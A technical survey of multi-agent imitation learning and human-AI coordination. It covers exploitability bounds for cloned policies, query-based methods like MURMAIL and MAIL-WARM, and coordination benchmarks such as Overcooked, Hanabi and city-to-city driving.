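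The driving results don't show which approach is better. The self-play baseline with 2.1% at-fault collisions was rewarded only for arriving safely, so it shows how self-play performs with neither a human anchor nor designed rules. A few extra reward terms, such as one for keeping to the correct lane, might have narrowed the gap. A fair test would train a policy with GIGAFLOW's rewards and an anchored policy on the same scenes for the same number of steps. It would also count both the hours people spent tuning the rewards and the minutes of human driving used for the anchor.

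## Why a good copy of the demonstrators can still be exploited

Researchers usually judge imitation policies by the reward they earn when every agent follows its imitation policy. In a competitive or mixed game, an agent may face an opponent who does things the demonstrators never did. Policies that match the demonstrators perfectly in every recorded situation can still lose badly to that opponent. Most theorems about this problem concern imitation without rewards.

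### Matching value and removing the incentive to deviate

Let $\hat{\pi}$ be the clones' joint policy, $\pi^E$ the demonstrators' joint policy, and $V_i(\pi)$ the total reward that agent $i$ can expect when everyone follows $\pi$. There are two ways to measure how good the clones are:

$$\text{ValueGap}(\hat{\pi}) = \max_i \left[V_i(\pi^E) - V_i(\hat{\pi})\right]$$

$$\text{NashGap}(\hat{\pi}) = \max_i \left[\max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \hat{\pi}_{-i}) - V_i(\hat{\pi})\right]$$

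Here $\hat{\pi}_{-i}$ stands for the clones of all agents except $i$. The value gap compares the clones with the demonstrators, while the Nash gap compares each clone with the best policy its agent could use against the other clones. Papers on two-player zero-sum games often define the Nash gap as the sum of the two players' possible gains instead of the larger one, which at most doubles it.

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction for stochastic games and credits Kevin Waugh and colleagues with the same idea for one-shot games. Its example is a navigation app that learns to recommend routes by imitating an earlier version of itself. The new routes only have to be as good as the old ones if all drivers obey, but if drivers can ignore the app, it must also give them no more reason to do so than the old version did.

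Tang and colleagues call the difference in these incentives the regret gap. When the demonstrators play an equilibrium, nobody has an incentive to deviate from their policies, so the regret gap equals the incentive to deviate from the clones' policies. When the demonstrators don't play an equilibrium, even a perfect copy has their weaknesses. For example, the clone of human rock-paper-scissors players loses to an opponent who always plays paper. For a warehouse operator who controls every robot, the value gap is a sufficient measure, and the usual bounds for single-agent imitation also apply to it.

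### A state that nobody recorded

Suppose two players play a zero-sum game. Player 1 can stay, which ends the game with a reward of 1 for player 1, or leave. If player 1 leaves, player 2 chooses between A, which gives player 1 a reward of 0, and B, which gives 3. In the demonstrations, player 1 always stays because player 2 would choose A, so the recordings never show player 2's choice.

The clone of player 1 also stays. The clone of player 2 has no data on whether to choose A or B, so it picks one at random. Its imitation error on the recorded states is zero, and so is the value gap. But player 1 would now earn an average of 1.5 by leaving, compared with 1 by staying, so the Nash gap is 0.5.

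Tang and colleagues split the gain from a deviation into three parts, which in this example are

$$\underbrace{1.5 - 1}_{\text{gain against the clones}} = \underbrace{(1.5 - 0)}_{\text{clones' weaker response}} + \underbrace{(0 - 1)}_{\text{gain against the demonstrators}} + \underbrace{(1 - 1)}_{\text{value gap}}$$

Ordinary imitation reduces only the last part. The first depends on what the clones do in states that arise only after a deviation.

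A cleverer guess wouldn't help, because the recordings would look exactly the same in a mirror-image game with the rewards for A and B swapped. If the clone picks B with probability $q$, leaving gains player 1 $3q - 1$ in the original game and $3(1-q) - 1$ in its mirror image. The larger of these gains is smallest at $q = 1/2$, where both are 0.5. So as long as player 1's clone always stays, as in the recordings, no algorithm can guarantee a smaller gap, even with a million such recordings. A single recording of player 2 choosing A would close the gap.

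Exploitation can do much more damage in longer games. Tang and colleagues proved that the regret gap can grow in proportion to episode length, even when the clones visit every state and take every action exactly as often as the demonstrators. MAGAIL and similar methods aim to match these frequencies, so they can leave the clones exploitable even when they succeed completely.

### How much coverage cloning needs

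Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, worked out how many recordings behaviour cloning needs for a small Nash gap. They consider a two-player zero-sum game in which the demonstrators play a Nash equilibrium $(\mu^E, \nu^E)$. With $N$ recordings, the clones $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\nu}$ satisfy

$$\text{NashGap}(\hat{\mu}, \hat{\nu}) \le C \cdot \frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sqrt{\frac{|S|\, k \log^2(2|S|/\delta)}{N}}$$

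with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $k$ is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions. Because of the square root, halving the bound takes four times as many recordings.

The factor $C$ measures coverage:

$$C = \max_{\mu \in \text{BR}(\hat{\nu})} \max_s \frac{d^{\mu, \nu^E}(s)}{d^{\mu^E, \nu^E}(s)} + \max_{\nu \in \text{BR}(\hat{\mu})} \max_s \frac{d^{\mu^E, \nu}(s)}{d^{\mu^E, \nu^E}(s)}$$

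$\text{BR}(\hat{\nu})$ is the set of best responses to the clone $\hat{\nu}$, and $d^{\mu,\nu}(s)$ is how often state $s$ comes up when the players follow $\mu$ and $\nu$. In the first term, the policy that best exploits player 2's clone plays against the real player 2, and the ratio compares how often it reaches each state with how often that state appears in the recordings. If it spends half its time in a state that makes up 1% of the recordings, the ratio is 50, and the same guarantee requires 2,500 times as many recordings as with a ratio of 1. If that state never appears in the recordings, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

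This condition cannot simply be dropped. For any algorithm that learns only from recordings, Freihaut and colleagues construct a game with infinite $C$ in which the two players' possible gains add up to at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Neither unlimited recordings nor complete knowledge of the transition probabilities reduces this total. In the earlier construction by Tang and colleagues, by contrast, a learner who knew the transition probabilities could steer back to the recorded states.

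A clone can still be exploited even if the recordings cover every state that a best response to the demonstrators would reach. The example with A and B meets this condition, since player 1's best response to the demonstrating player 2 is to stay. But against the clone, player 1 gets a higher reward by leaving.

*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar three-state game to prove that recordings must also cover such "irrational" deviations. The paper defines $C_{\max}$ as the worst coverage ratio over best responses to every possible policy. In the worst case, any algorithm that learns from a fixed set of recordings needs at least on the order of $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ recordings to reach a gap of $\varepsilon$. Cloning needs on the order of $C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$, so its data needs grow at the slowest rate possible for such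 an algorithm as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

### Asking the demonstrator about unrecorded states

A demonstrator who is still available can say what to do in the missing states. DAgger queries the demonstrator about states that the learner reaches on its own, but in a game the learner also needs answers for states that an opponent could steer it into. BLADES, an algorithm by Tang and colleagues, gets these answers by going through every possible deviation, and with 72 states and four actions, a single player already has $4^{72}$ (about $10^{43}$) deterministic policies.

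The 2025 papers by Freihaut and colleagues replace this search with reinforcement learning. In the first, MURMAIL (maximum uncertainty response multi-agent imitation learning) repeats these steps for each player:

1. Freeze the current clone $\mu_k$ and train an opponent to reach states where the clone differs most from the demonstrator. The opponent's reward in state $s$ is $\lVert \mu^E(\cdot \mid s) - \mu_k(\cdot \mid s) \rVert^2$.
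2. Let the two play, ask the demonstrator for an action in one of the states they reach, and shift the clone towards it.

The learner doesn't know the demonstrator's action probabilities, but two independent answers $a$ and $a'$ in the same state are enough to estimate the opponent's reward without bias:

$$\mathbb{1}[a = a'] - 2\mu_k(a \mid s) + \sum_b \mu_k(b \mid s)^2$$

This reward measures only disagreement, so the method never needs the rewards of the game itself.

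In the second paper, MAIL-WARM explores first and clones afterwards:

1. Let the demonstrator play as player 2. For every state and every step of the episode, train player 1 to reach that state at that step.
2. Pick one of the resulting policies for player 1 at random, play an episode against the demonstrator, and record the demonstrator's actions. Repeat this many times.
3. Clone player 2 from these recordings, then swap the players' roles and start again.

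The table shows how the amount of demonstrator data needed grows as the target gap $\varepsilon$ shrinks. MAIL-BRO is a version of MURMAIL that assumes an oracle can supply the best exploiter of the current clone.

| Method | What it requires | Growth of the data | Data needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Recordings with finite $C_{\max}$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 4 times as much |
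| MAIL-BRO | A demonstrator to ask and an oracle | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | 16 times as much |
| MURMAIL | A demonstrator to ask | $\varepsilon^{-8}$ | 256 times as much |
| MAIL-WARM | A demonstrator to ask | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 4 times as much |

MURMAIL's rate is high because its analysis bounds the gap by the square root of the clone's squared error. A gap of $\varepsilon$ therefore requires a squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$, which takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rounds. Each round trains a new opponent, which takes another $\varepsilon^{-4}$ queries, so the total is on the order of $\varepsilon^{-8}$. MAIL-WARM avoids multiplying the two because it trains its exploring policies only once.

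No method can improve on $\varepsilon^{-2}$, even if it can query a demonstrator, because the demonstrator's action probabilities are no easier to estimate than the bias of a coin. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 50% of the time from one that lands heads 51% of the time takes on the order of 10,000 tosses.

These rates leave out the size of the game. MAIL-WARM's published total is on the order of $H^7 |S|^3 k^3/\varepsilon^2$ queries, where $H$ is the length of an episode. This total appears to count only step 2, although the demonstrator also has to play throughout step 1. With the paper's settings, step 1 adds about $H^8 |S|^4 k^2/\varepsilon$ queries. For 72 states, four actions, ten-step episodes and a target gap of 0.1, the published total is roughly $2 \times 10^{16}$ queries, and step 1 adds roughly $4 \times 10^{17}$. These worst-case figures help to compare methods, but they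 are a poor guide to how many queries a real task would need.

A small experiment fits the theory. Two players race to a goal on a 3 × 3 grid, which gives 72 possible positions, and the first to arrive wins 1 from the other. The gap of the cloned policies stayed roughly constant as the number of recordings grew. It was lower when the recordings mixed several equilibria, and so covered more states, but adding recordings still didn't shrink it. Both MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM reduced the gap, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries. The demonstrator was a computed equilibrium that could be queried any number of times, unlike a person.

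### When a small imitation error is enough

In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) asked when a low imitation error guarantees a low Nash gap in games with any number of players. In general it doesn't, because no bound that shrinks to zero with the imitation error holds for every game.

One exception is when the demonstrators visit every state and the clones take each action in each state as often as the demonstrators do. The two are then identical. Matching only how often the demonstrators visit each state isn't enough. In a three-state cooperative game, Bergerault and colleagues give two policies that visit all states equally often, but one averages a reward of 2/3 per step and the other averages -1.

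The other exception is when every demonstrator has a dominant strategy, meaning a policy that is best whatever the others do. For $n$ players,

$$\text{NashGap}(\hat{\pi}) \le \frac{2 n\, \epsilon_{\text{BC}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{BC}}$ is the average difference between a clone's action probabilities and its demonstrator's, summed over actions, for the player with the largest difference. The average covers only states that the demonstrators visit. In the earlier example, if B gave player 1 only 0.8, staying would be dominant and the missing recording wouldn't matter.

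The guarantee is weak unless the clones are nearly perfect. With two players and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 40,000 times the error. Rewards lie between −1 and 1 per step, so the gap can never exceed 200. The bound is therefore informative only for errors below 0.005.

For the many games without dominant strategies, Bergerault and colleagues add a term for how far a player's best response can move when the other policies change slightly. This term can be large even when the best response gains the player little. In rock-paper-scissors, if an opponent plays rock 34% of the time and the other two options 33% each, the best response is to play paper every time, but it earns only 0.01 per game on average. Bergerault and colleagues argue that regularisation, such as a bonus for random play, makes best responses change more smoothly.

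### Generalising from similar states

The bounds by Freihaut and colleagues treat each state as unrelated to all others, so a recording of one chess position would provide no information about a nearly identical one. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption for linear Markov games ("Markov game" is another name for a stochastic game). In these games, $d$ numbers called features describe each state and action. When the other players play as the demonstrators do, an agent's expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in its features.

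The recordings then have to cover the relevant combinations of features instead of every state. An unrecorded state causes no difficulty if its features resemble those of recorded states. The features also have to be detailed enough. If all states had the same features, coverage would be perfect, but the clone couldn't tell them apart.

Viano and colleagues tested cloning on the grid race again, using three sets of features. Cloning failed with 288 features, one for each state and action, and with 80 features that described how states relate to each other. With 262 features from a linear neural network, the gap fell to zero. The failed clones fitted the recordings perfectly, so the training error did not reveal the failure.

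They also developed a method that queries the demonstrator, with a query bound that depends on $d$ and not on the number of states. The bound grows with $d^4$, so the method helps mainly in large games. On the grid, $d^4 = 80^4$ is about 41 million, while the corresponding factor for MAIL-WARM, $|S|^3 k^3$, is about 24 million.

A version with deep networks learned Connect Four from a perfect solver. The first player can always force a win in this game, so a perfect copy would win every game it started. Playing first, the plain clone won 54% of its games against the solver at its noisiest setting, but none against an opponent trained to exploit it. The version that queried the solver about states it had explored won 97% against the noisy solver and 21% against an exploiting opponent. This is a large improvement, but the policy is still easy to exploit, because it lost or drew most of the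 games against that opponent from a winning position.

### Which demonstrations to collect

More recordings of normal play may not make the copy any harder to exploit. The useful recordings show one player departing from normal play while the demonstrators in the other roles respond as they usually would. The Nash gap measures only one player's deviation at a time, so a team of five needs five sets of these recordings, one for each player who might deviate, rather than one for every combination of players.

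The deviating player doesn't have to be skilled, because the learner copies only the responses to it. MAIL-WARM, for example, discards the explorer's own actions. R2BC collects similar data by accident, since its demonstrator controls one agent among half-trained teammates. But those teammates may never reach the states that a deliberate opponent would aim for. If the demonstrator is available for only a few hours, it makes sense to train an opponent against the current clone first, then ask the demonstrator about the states where that opponent wins.

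### When rewards can close the gap

Adding rewards to the recordings doesn't remove the need for coverage. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) shows this with a one-step game. The table gives player 1's reward, which player 2 wants to keep low.

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: up | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Player 1: down | not recorded | 0.75 |

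The equilibrium is up and left if the missing reward is 0, and down and right if it is 1. The recordings contain both outcomes but don't show which is the equilibrium. For any pair of policies, the amounts each player could gain by changing policy alone add up to at least 0.25 in one of the two games. Cui and Du proved that a dataset with rewards is sufficient to learn an equilibrium if it covers everything that can happen when one player follows the equilibrium and the other does anything, and that no weaker coverage condition is enough.

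A KL penalty towards an anchor policy doesn't remove this condition either. In *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that with the penalty, the bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ recordings instead of the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 100 times as much data reduces it by a factor of 100 instead of 10. But they measure the gap in a game where the penalty also applies to deviating players. In the example with A and B, an anchor that always stays would make the penalty for leaving infinite, so this gap would be zero. A real opponent faces no penalty and would still gain 0.5.

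Training with rewards can close the gap if the agents can also try things out. In *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) proved that self-play can come within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game without a demonstrator. This takes on the order of $H^4 |S| A B/\varepsilon^2$ environment steps, where $A$ and $B$ are the players' numbers of actions. Unlike the MA-TLQL bound, this bound doesn't assume that agents will try every joint action, because a bonus for rarely tried actions makes them explore. However, it holds only after about $|S| A B H^{10}$ steps, which is more than $10^{13}$ for the grid race with ten-step episodes.

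This repair works only if player 1 explores. If self-play starts from the clones and player 1 always stays, player 2 never gets to practise its response to leaving. If player 1 instead leaves at random in 1% of games, player 2 can practise about 100 times in 10,000 games and learn to choose A. Random exploration rarely finds an exploit that takes a long sequence of unusual moves. If the exploit needs five in a row and the agent tries each 1% of the time, the full sequence comes up on average once in 10 billion attempts.

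Exploiters like those in AlphaStar's league are better suited to finding such sequences. Clones can also be tested in practice by freezing them and training an exploiter against them with the game's rewards. The extra reward the exploiter earns over the clone it replaces is a lower bound on the Nash gap. If it earns no extra reward, the clones may be safe, or the exploiter may not have trained for long enough.

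## Performance with new partners and in new settings

An exploiter tests a policy against a new opponent. Trained agents may also meet new partners, who share their goal but coordinate differently. The agents may have to work in a larger or smaller team, or in a setting where they never trained.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. The path-finding policy PRIMAL worked in much larger teams than it had trained in, but every agent was a copy of the same policy, so none of them met an unfamiliar partner. PegMARL was also tested with more agents, but its teams were larger from the start of training, so those tests measured how well agents learn in a larger team rather than how well they adapt to one after training.

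New partners can also be more of a problem than new opponents. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that prepares for the worst can only gain from the other player's mistakes. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate the difference with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent picks a move that guarantees it a reward of at least 3, and gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent picks a move that would earn them 8 if its partner responded correctly, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1.

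### Cross-play

Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. Let $S(\pi_i, \pi_j)$ be the average return when the agent from run $i$ plays with the agent from run $j$. For $n$ runs, the self-play and cross-play scores are

$$\text{SP} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i S(\pi_i, \pi_i) \qquad \text{XP} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} S(\pi_i, \pi_j)$$

Suppose ten runs of the earlier two-car game end with five agents that keep left and five that keep right. The self-play score is a perfect 1, as it would be if all ten had learned to keep left. But each agent is compatible with only four of the other nine, so the cross-play score is 0.44.

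A high cross-play score can also be misleading. If all ten runs learn to keep left, cross-play is 1, but the agents would fail every time with a partner who keeps right. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, therefore also pair agents that learned by different methods. Researchers often call coordination with agents from other runs of the same method "zero-shot coordination", and coordination with any unfamiliar partner, including a person, "ad-hoc teamplay".

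### Overcooked with a clone as training partner

Many of the tests with people use a research environment that Carroll and colleagues built as a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup. Each delivery earns a shared reward of 20. One of the five standard kitchens, Coordination Ring, is a narrow loop where the cooks block each other unless they move around it in the same direction.

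Carroll and colleagues recorded 12 to 17 games between two people in each kitchen. They cloned a policy from half of these games and trained an agent to play well with it. They cloned a second policy from the other half to serve as a simulated human for testing. Agents trained by self-play did far worse with this simulated human than with themselves, and much worse than the agent trained with the first clone.

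Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with a clone earned significantly more than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and than agents trained in a population that learned together (p < 0.01). It led in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two types in the rest. Its lead was smaller than in simulation, possibly because people learned to work around the inflexible self-play agents, which a clone can't do.

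This experiment doesn't establish that the data helped because it came from humans. A clone also acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so its partner has to learn to handle more situations, and that alone could explain the result. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely but didn't rule it out.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to get the same benefit from simulated partners alone. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), has two stages:

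1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random start. Save each one before training, halfway to its final reward, and at the end.
2. Freeze these 96 policies and train a new agent to play well with all of them.

Partners trained from different starts follow different conventions, and the saved versions of each partner differ in skill. Without this variety in skill, performance dropped by more than half. When tested with a model trained to imitate human play, FCP agents delivered 10.6 soups per episode, compared with 4.7 for agents that had trained only with fully trained partners. Increasing the number of separately trained partners from 4 to 32 raised deliveries from 8.4 to 10.6, and increasing it to 128 added almost nothing.

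In a study with 114 people, teams delivered more soups on average with an FCP agent than with an agent trained by self-play, in a population, or alongside a human clone (p < 0.001 for each). People also preferred FCP to the agent trained alongside a clone, though this result was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). FCP agents used both cooking pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

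However, the clone in this comparison had learned from only half of five human games per kitchen, fewer than in the earlier study. FCP also required 33 billion environment steps, a billion for each of the 32 partners and a billion for the final agent. The result shows that a large population of simulated partners, trained for many steps, can replace a few human games in Overcooked.

### Making the partners differ on purpose

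Agents trained from different random starts don't necessarily learn different conventions. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) adds a bonus for variety in the population's actions. But different actions don't always mean different conventions, since two cooks can take different routes to the same pot and still be compatible.

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, use cross-play to measure the difference instead. Their method, CoMeDi, trains conventions one after another. Convention $\pi_n$ minimises

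$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_n) = -J(\pi_n, \pi_n) + \alpha J(\pi_n, \pi^*) - \beta J_M(\pi_n, \pi^*)$$

Here $J$ is the average return of a pair, and $\pi^*$ is the earlier convention that works best with $\pi_n$. The first term rewards success in self-play, and the second penalises success with $\pi^*$.

With these two terms alone, agents can cheat by using "handshakes". For example, a cook might put a plate in an odd place at the start, then stop working if its partner doesn't respond as a copy of the cook would. Cross-play scores are then low even though the two strategies are otherwise the same. The third term, mixed-play, prevents this. An episode begins with a random mixture of self-play and cross-play actions, then switches to self-play without notice, and only the second part counts. A cook that stops working after a failed handshake now loses reward once the episode switches to self-play.

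In a test game on a short line, agents trained without mixed-play stepped off the line in 16% of cross-play games, which ended the game with a large penalty. Agents trained with $\beta$ at 0.5 never did. With $\beta$ at 1.0, the new convention was too similar to the old one and followed an identical path in 24% of games.

The final agent learns by self-play and by cloning the games of all the conventions, which serve as its demonstrators. With 25 people in Coordination Ring, it averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for the version without mixed-play and 2.08 for plain self-play (p < 0.001 for both). The same people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

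Sarkar and colleagues also checked which of eight conventions people followed. Twenty of the 25 people mostly followed the first, which plain self-play had found, and three of the eight conventions were almost never the best match for what happened in a game. Plain self-play still scored worst, even though it had learned the convention that most people mainly used. Nobody kept to one convention throughout, and the self-play agent had no practice with partners who departed from its convention.

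### Getting more from a few human games

A partner model cloned from human games needs a lot of data to work in many kitchens. A network with random weights starts with roughly random actions, so it has to learn both how to cook and how people cook from that data. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) reduces the data needed by first training the network through self-play across many kitchens, then cloning human play starting from those weights. This assumes that people act more like an optimal player than like a random one.

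The clones were trained on 20 games, each in a different kitchen. A clone that started from random weights never delivered a soup in the five test kitchens. With the prior, the clones earned rewards much closer to those of the simulated human who played the training games. Both kinds of clone predicted held-out actions about equally well, because the human waits on more than half of all steps and a clone can score well by predicting "wait".

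Agents trained with the better models earned the most reward in nearly all the test kitchens, though sometimes by a small margin. Agents trained with the failed clone did worse than those trained by plain self-play, which uses no model of people. A program fitted to human data supplied both the recordings and the test partner, so no real people took part.

### Hanabi with 3,079 human games

Programs trained by self-play have averaged 24.61 out of 25 in Hanabi, but their hints can be meaningless to other players. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (AH2AC2) tests how well agents with little human data play with human-like partners. It releases 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games. The test partners were trained to imitate the play in nearly 148,000 games, then improved by self-play with a KL penalty. Researchers can't download these partners but can play 1,000 test games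 with them through an online service.

The table gives the average scores of the first methods tried.

| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Agent trained with a clone | Public set | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Anchored self-play | Public set | 12.76 | 14.03 |
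| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Clone alone | Public set | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Agent trained with a clone | Full set | 22.59 | 18.80 |

In the two-player game, the best method that met the data limit used no human games. Off-belief learning starts with agents that interpret a hint only by what it literally reveals, which makes them less likely to develop private codes. Other-play stops agents from relying on arbitrary choices between equivalent options, such as which colour means "play this card".

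The last row suggests that human data outperforms the alternatives once there is enough of it, although the agent in that row had an advantage because its training partner and the test partners learned from the same games. The test partners also only approximate people. In two-player games, their most likely action matched the human's 63% of the time.

FCP did much worse here than its Overcooked results suggest, although its population had 144 saved policies. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, scored 9.91 with two players and 14.62 with three over 100 games when the prompt described the human conventions. Much stronger models now exist, so these two scores are out of date.

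### Training in many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens, since a fixed routine that works in one fails in the next. Jha and colleagues tested this with Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), which is self-play in randomly generated kitchens. Their generator can build about $10^{17}$ kitchens and runs 10 million steps a minute, so a training run of 3 billion steps takes about five hours.

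Agents trained in a single kitchen, including Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) agents, earned no reward in 100 new kitchens. Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC) agents could still cook in them, even with partners from other training runs.

Eighty people then played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. CEC agents had never seen these kitchens, while the other agents had trained in them. CEC scored higher than FCP (p < 0.001) but lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes the training partner act partly at random. People still rated CEC better than E3T and collided with it less. CEC may have missed the highest score because it gives way too readily. Training the agents for an extra 100 million steps in one kitchen improved cross-play there but made them worse in new kitchens.

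Varied environments don't remove every arbitrary choice, though. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. A rule such as "meet at the upper goal" works wherever the goals are, so moving them doesn't discourage agents from using it. CEC agents handled new goal positions, but when their partners were also new, they received only about half as much reward as agents trained with CECP, the paper's own method.

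CECP applies FCP's method to CEC agents. It saves copies of them at three stages of training, then trains a new agent with these frozen copies as partners in generated kitchens. The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does. Without this prediction task, cross-play scores were clearly lower.

In a test with 73 people in two standard kitchens, CECP scored significantly higher than FCP, CEC, CoMeDi and two other methods, although it had never trained in those kitchens. Its training partners were less varied than CoMeDi's by a statistical measure (0.30 against 0.43), so partner variety alone can't explain its lead. None of the other methods had learned from human games, so the result doesn't show whether human data would have helped further.

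### Driving in a new city

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani et al., 2026) combines demonstrations from one city with self-play in another. Its method, NOMAD, first clones a policy from 3,200 scenes recorded in Boston. It then generates traffic on a map of Singapore, using Singapore's speed limits and traffic density, and trains the policy further there through self-play. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the Boston clone. Agents receive a reward of 1 for reaching their goal and a penalty of 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road.

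| Policy | Information from Singapore | Trips completed | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston clone | None | 42% | 0.680 |
| Singapore clone | 3,200 recorded scenes | 55% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD | Map, speed limits, traffic density | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |

Realism measures how closely the simulated traffic resembles recorded human driving in Singapore. The ranges for NOMAD cover policies saved at different points in training, and the policies that completed more trips were slightly less realistic.

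Training on the Singapore map and anchoring to the Boston clone both contributed to the results. Self-play in Boston improved performance in Singapore much less than self-play on the Singapore map. Policies trained by self-play in Singapore without the Boston clone completed nearly all trips but drove less like people. Adding the 3,200 Singapore recordings to the full procedure brought only a modest further gain.

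These results mostly measure performance on new roads rather than with new partners. The Boston clone left the road in 36% of trips but collided in only 4%. The same policy drove every car in the main test, so the share of completed trips measures self-play performance. The 2026 driving experiment with human logs had the opposite weakness, because the recorded cars could not react to the policy's driving.

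The map also includes the direction of traffic, so NOMAD doesn't need demonstrations to learn which side to drive on. But maps don't show local customs, such as whether drivers let others merge or how long they wait at a junction. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues list this as a limitation.

### Human data or varied partners

The case for human data is strongest when there are many possible conventions. The speaker and listener task has 6,840 possible languages, so 32 separately trained partners would cover fewer than one in 200 of them. In Overcooked's Coordination Ring, there are only two directions of travel, and a cook can see which way its partner is going. This difference may be why FCP did well in Overcooked and poorly in Hanabi. Off-belief learning did well in Hanabi by avoiding arbitrary conventions rather than covering them all.

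Demonstrations reflect the conventions of the people who provided them. The games used in the AH2AC2 challenge all follow a set of conventions popular on one website. An agent trained on them may misread the hints of people who learned the game elsewhere, and the challenge can't test for this because its test partners learned from the same website.

A clone may not represent its own population well. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how much of the cooking and delivering cloned Overcooked players did with how much was done by the people they were trained to imitate. The clones didn't cover the full range of human play, which makes them less useful both as training partners and as substitutes for people in tests.

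Training can combine human recordings with simulated partners. Strouse and colleagues suggested adding human-like play to a varied population, and *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains agents with a generative model of partners, which can learn from simulated players or human games. The recordings can supply conventions that self-play is unlikely to find, while the simulated partners prepare the agent for people who play differently from those recorded.
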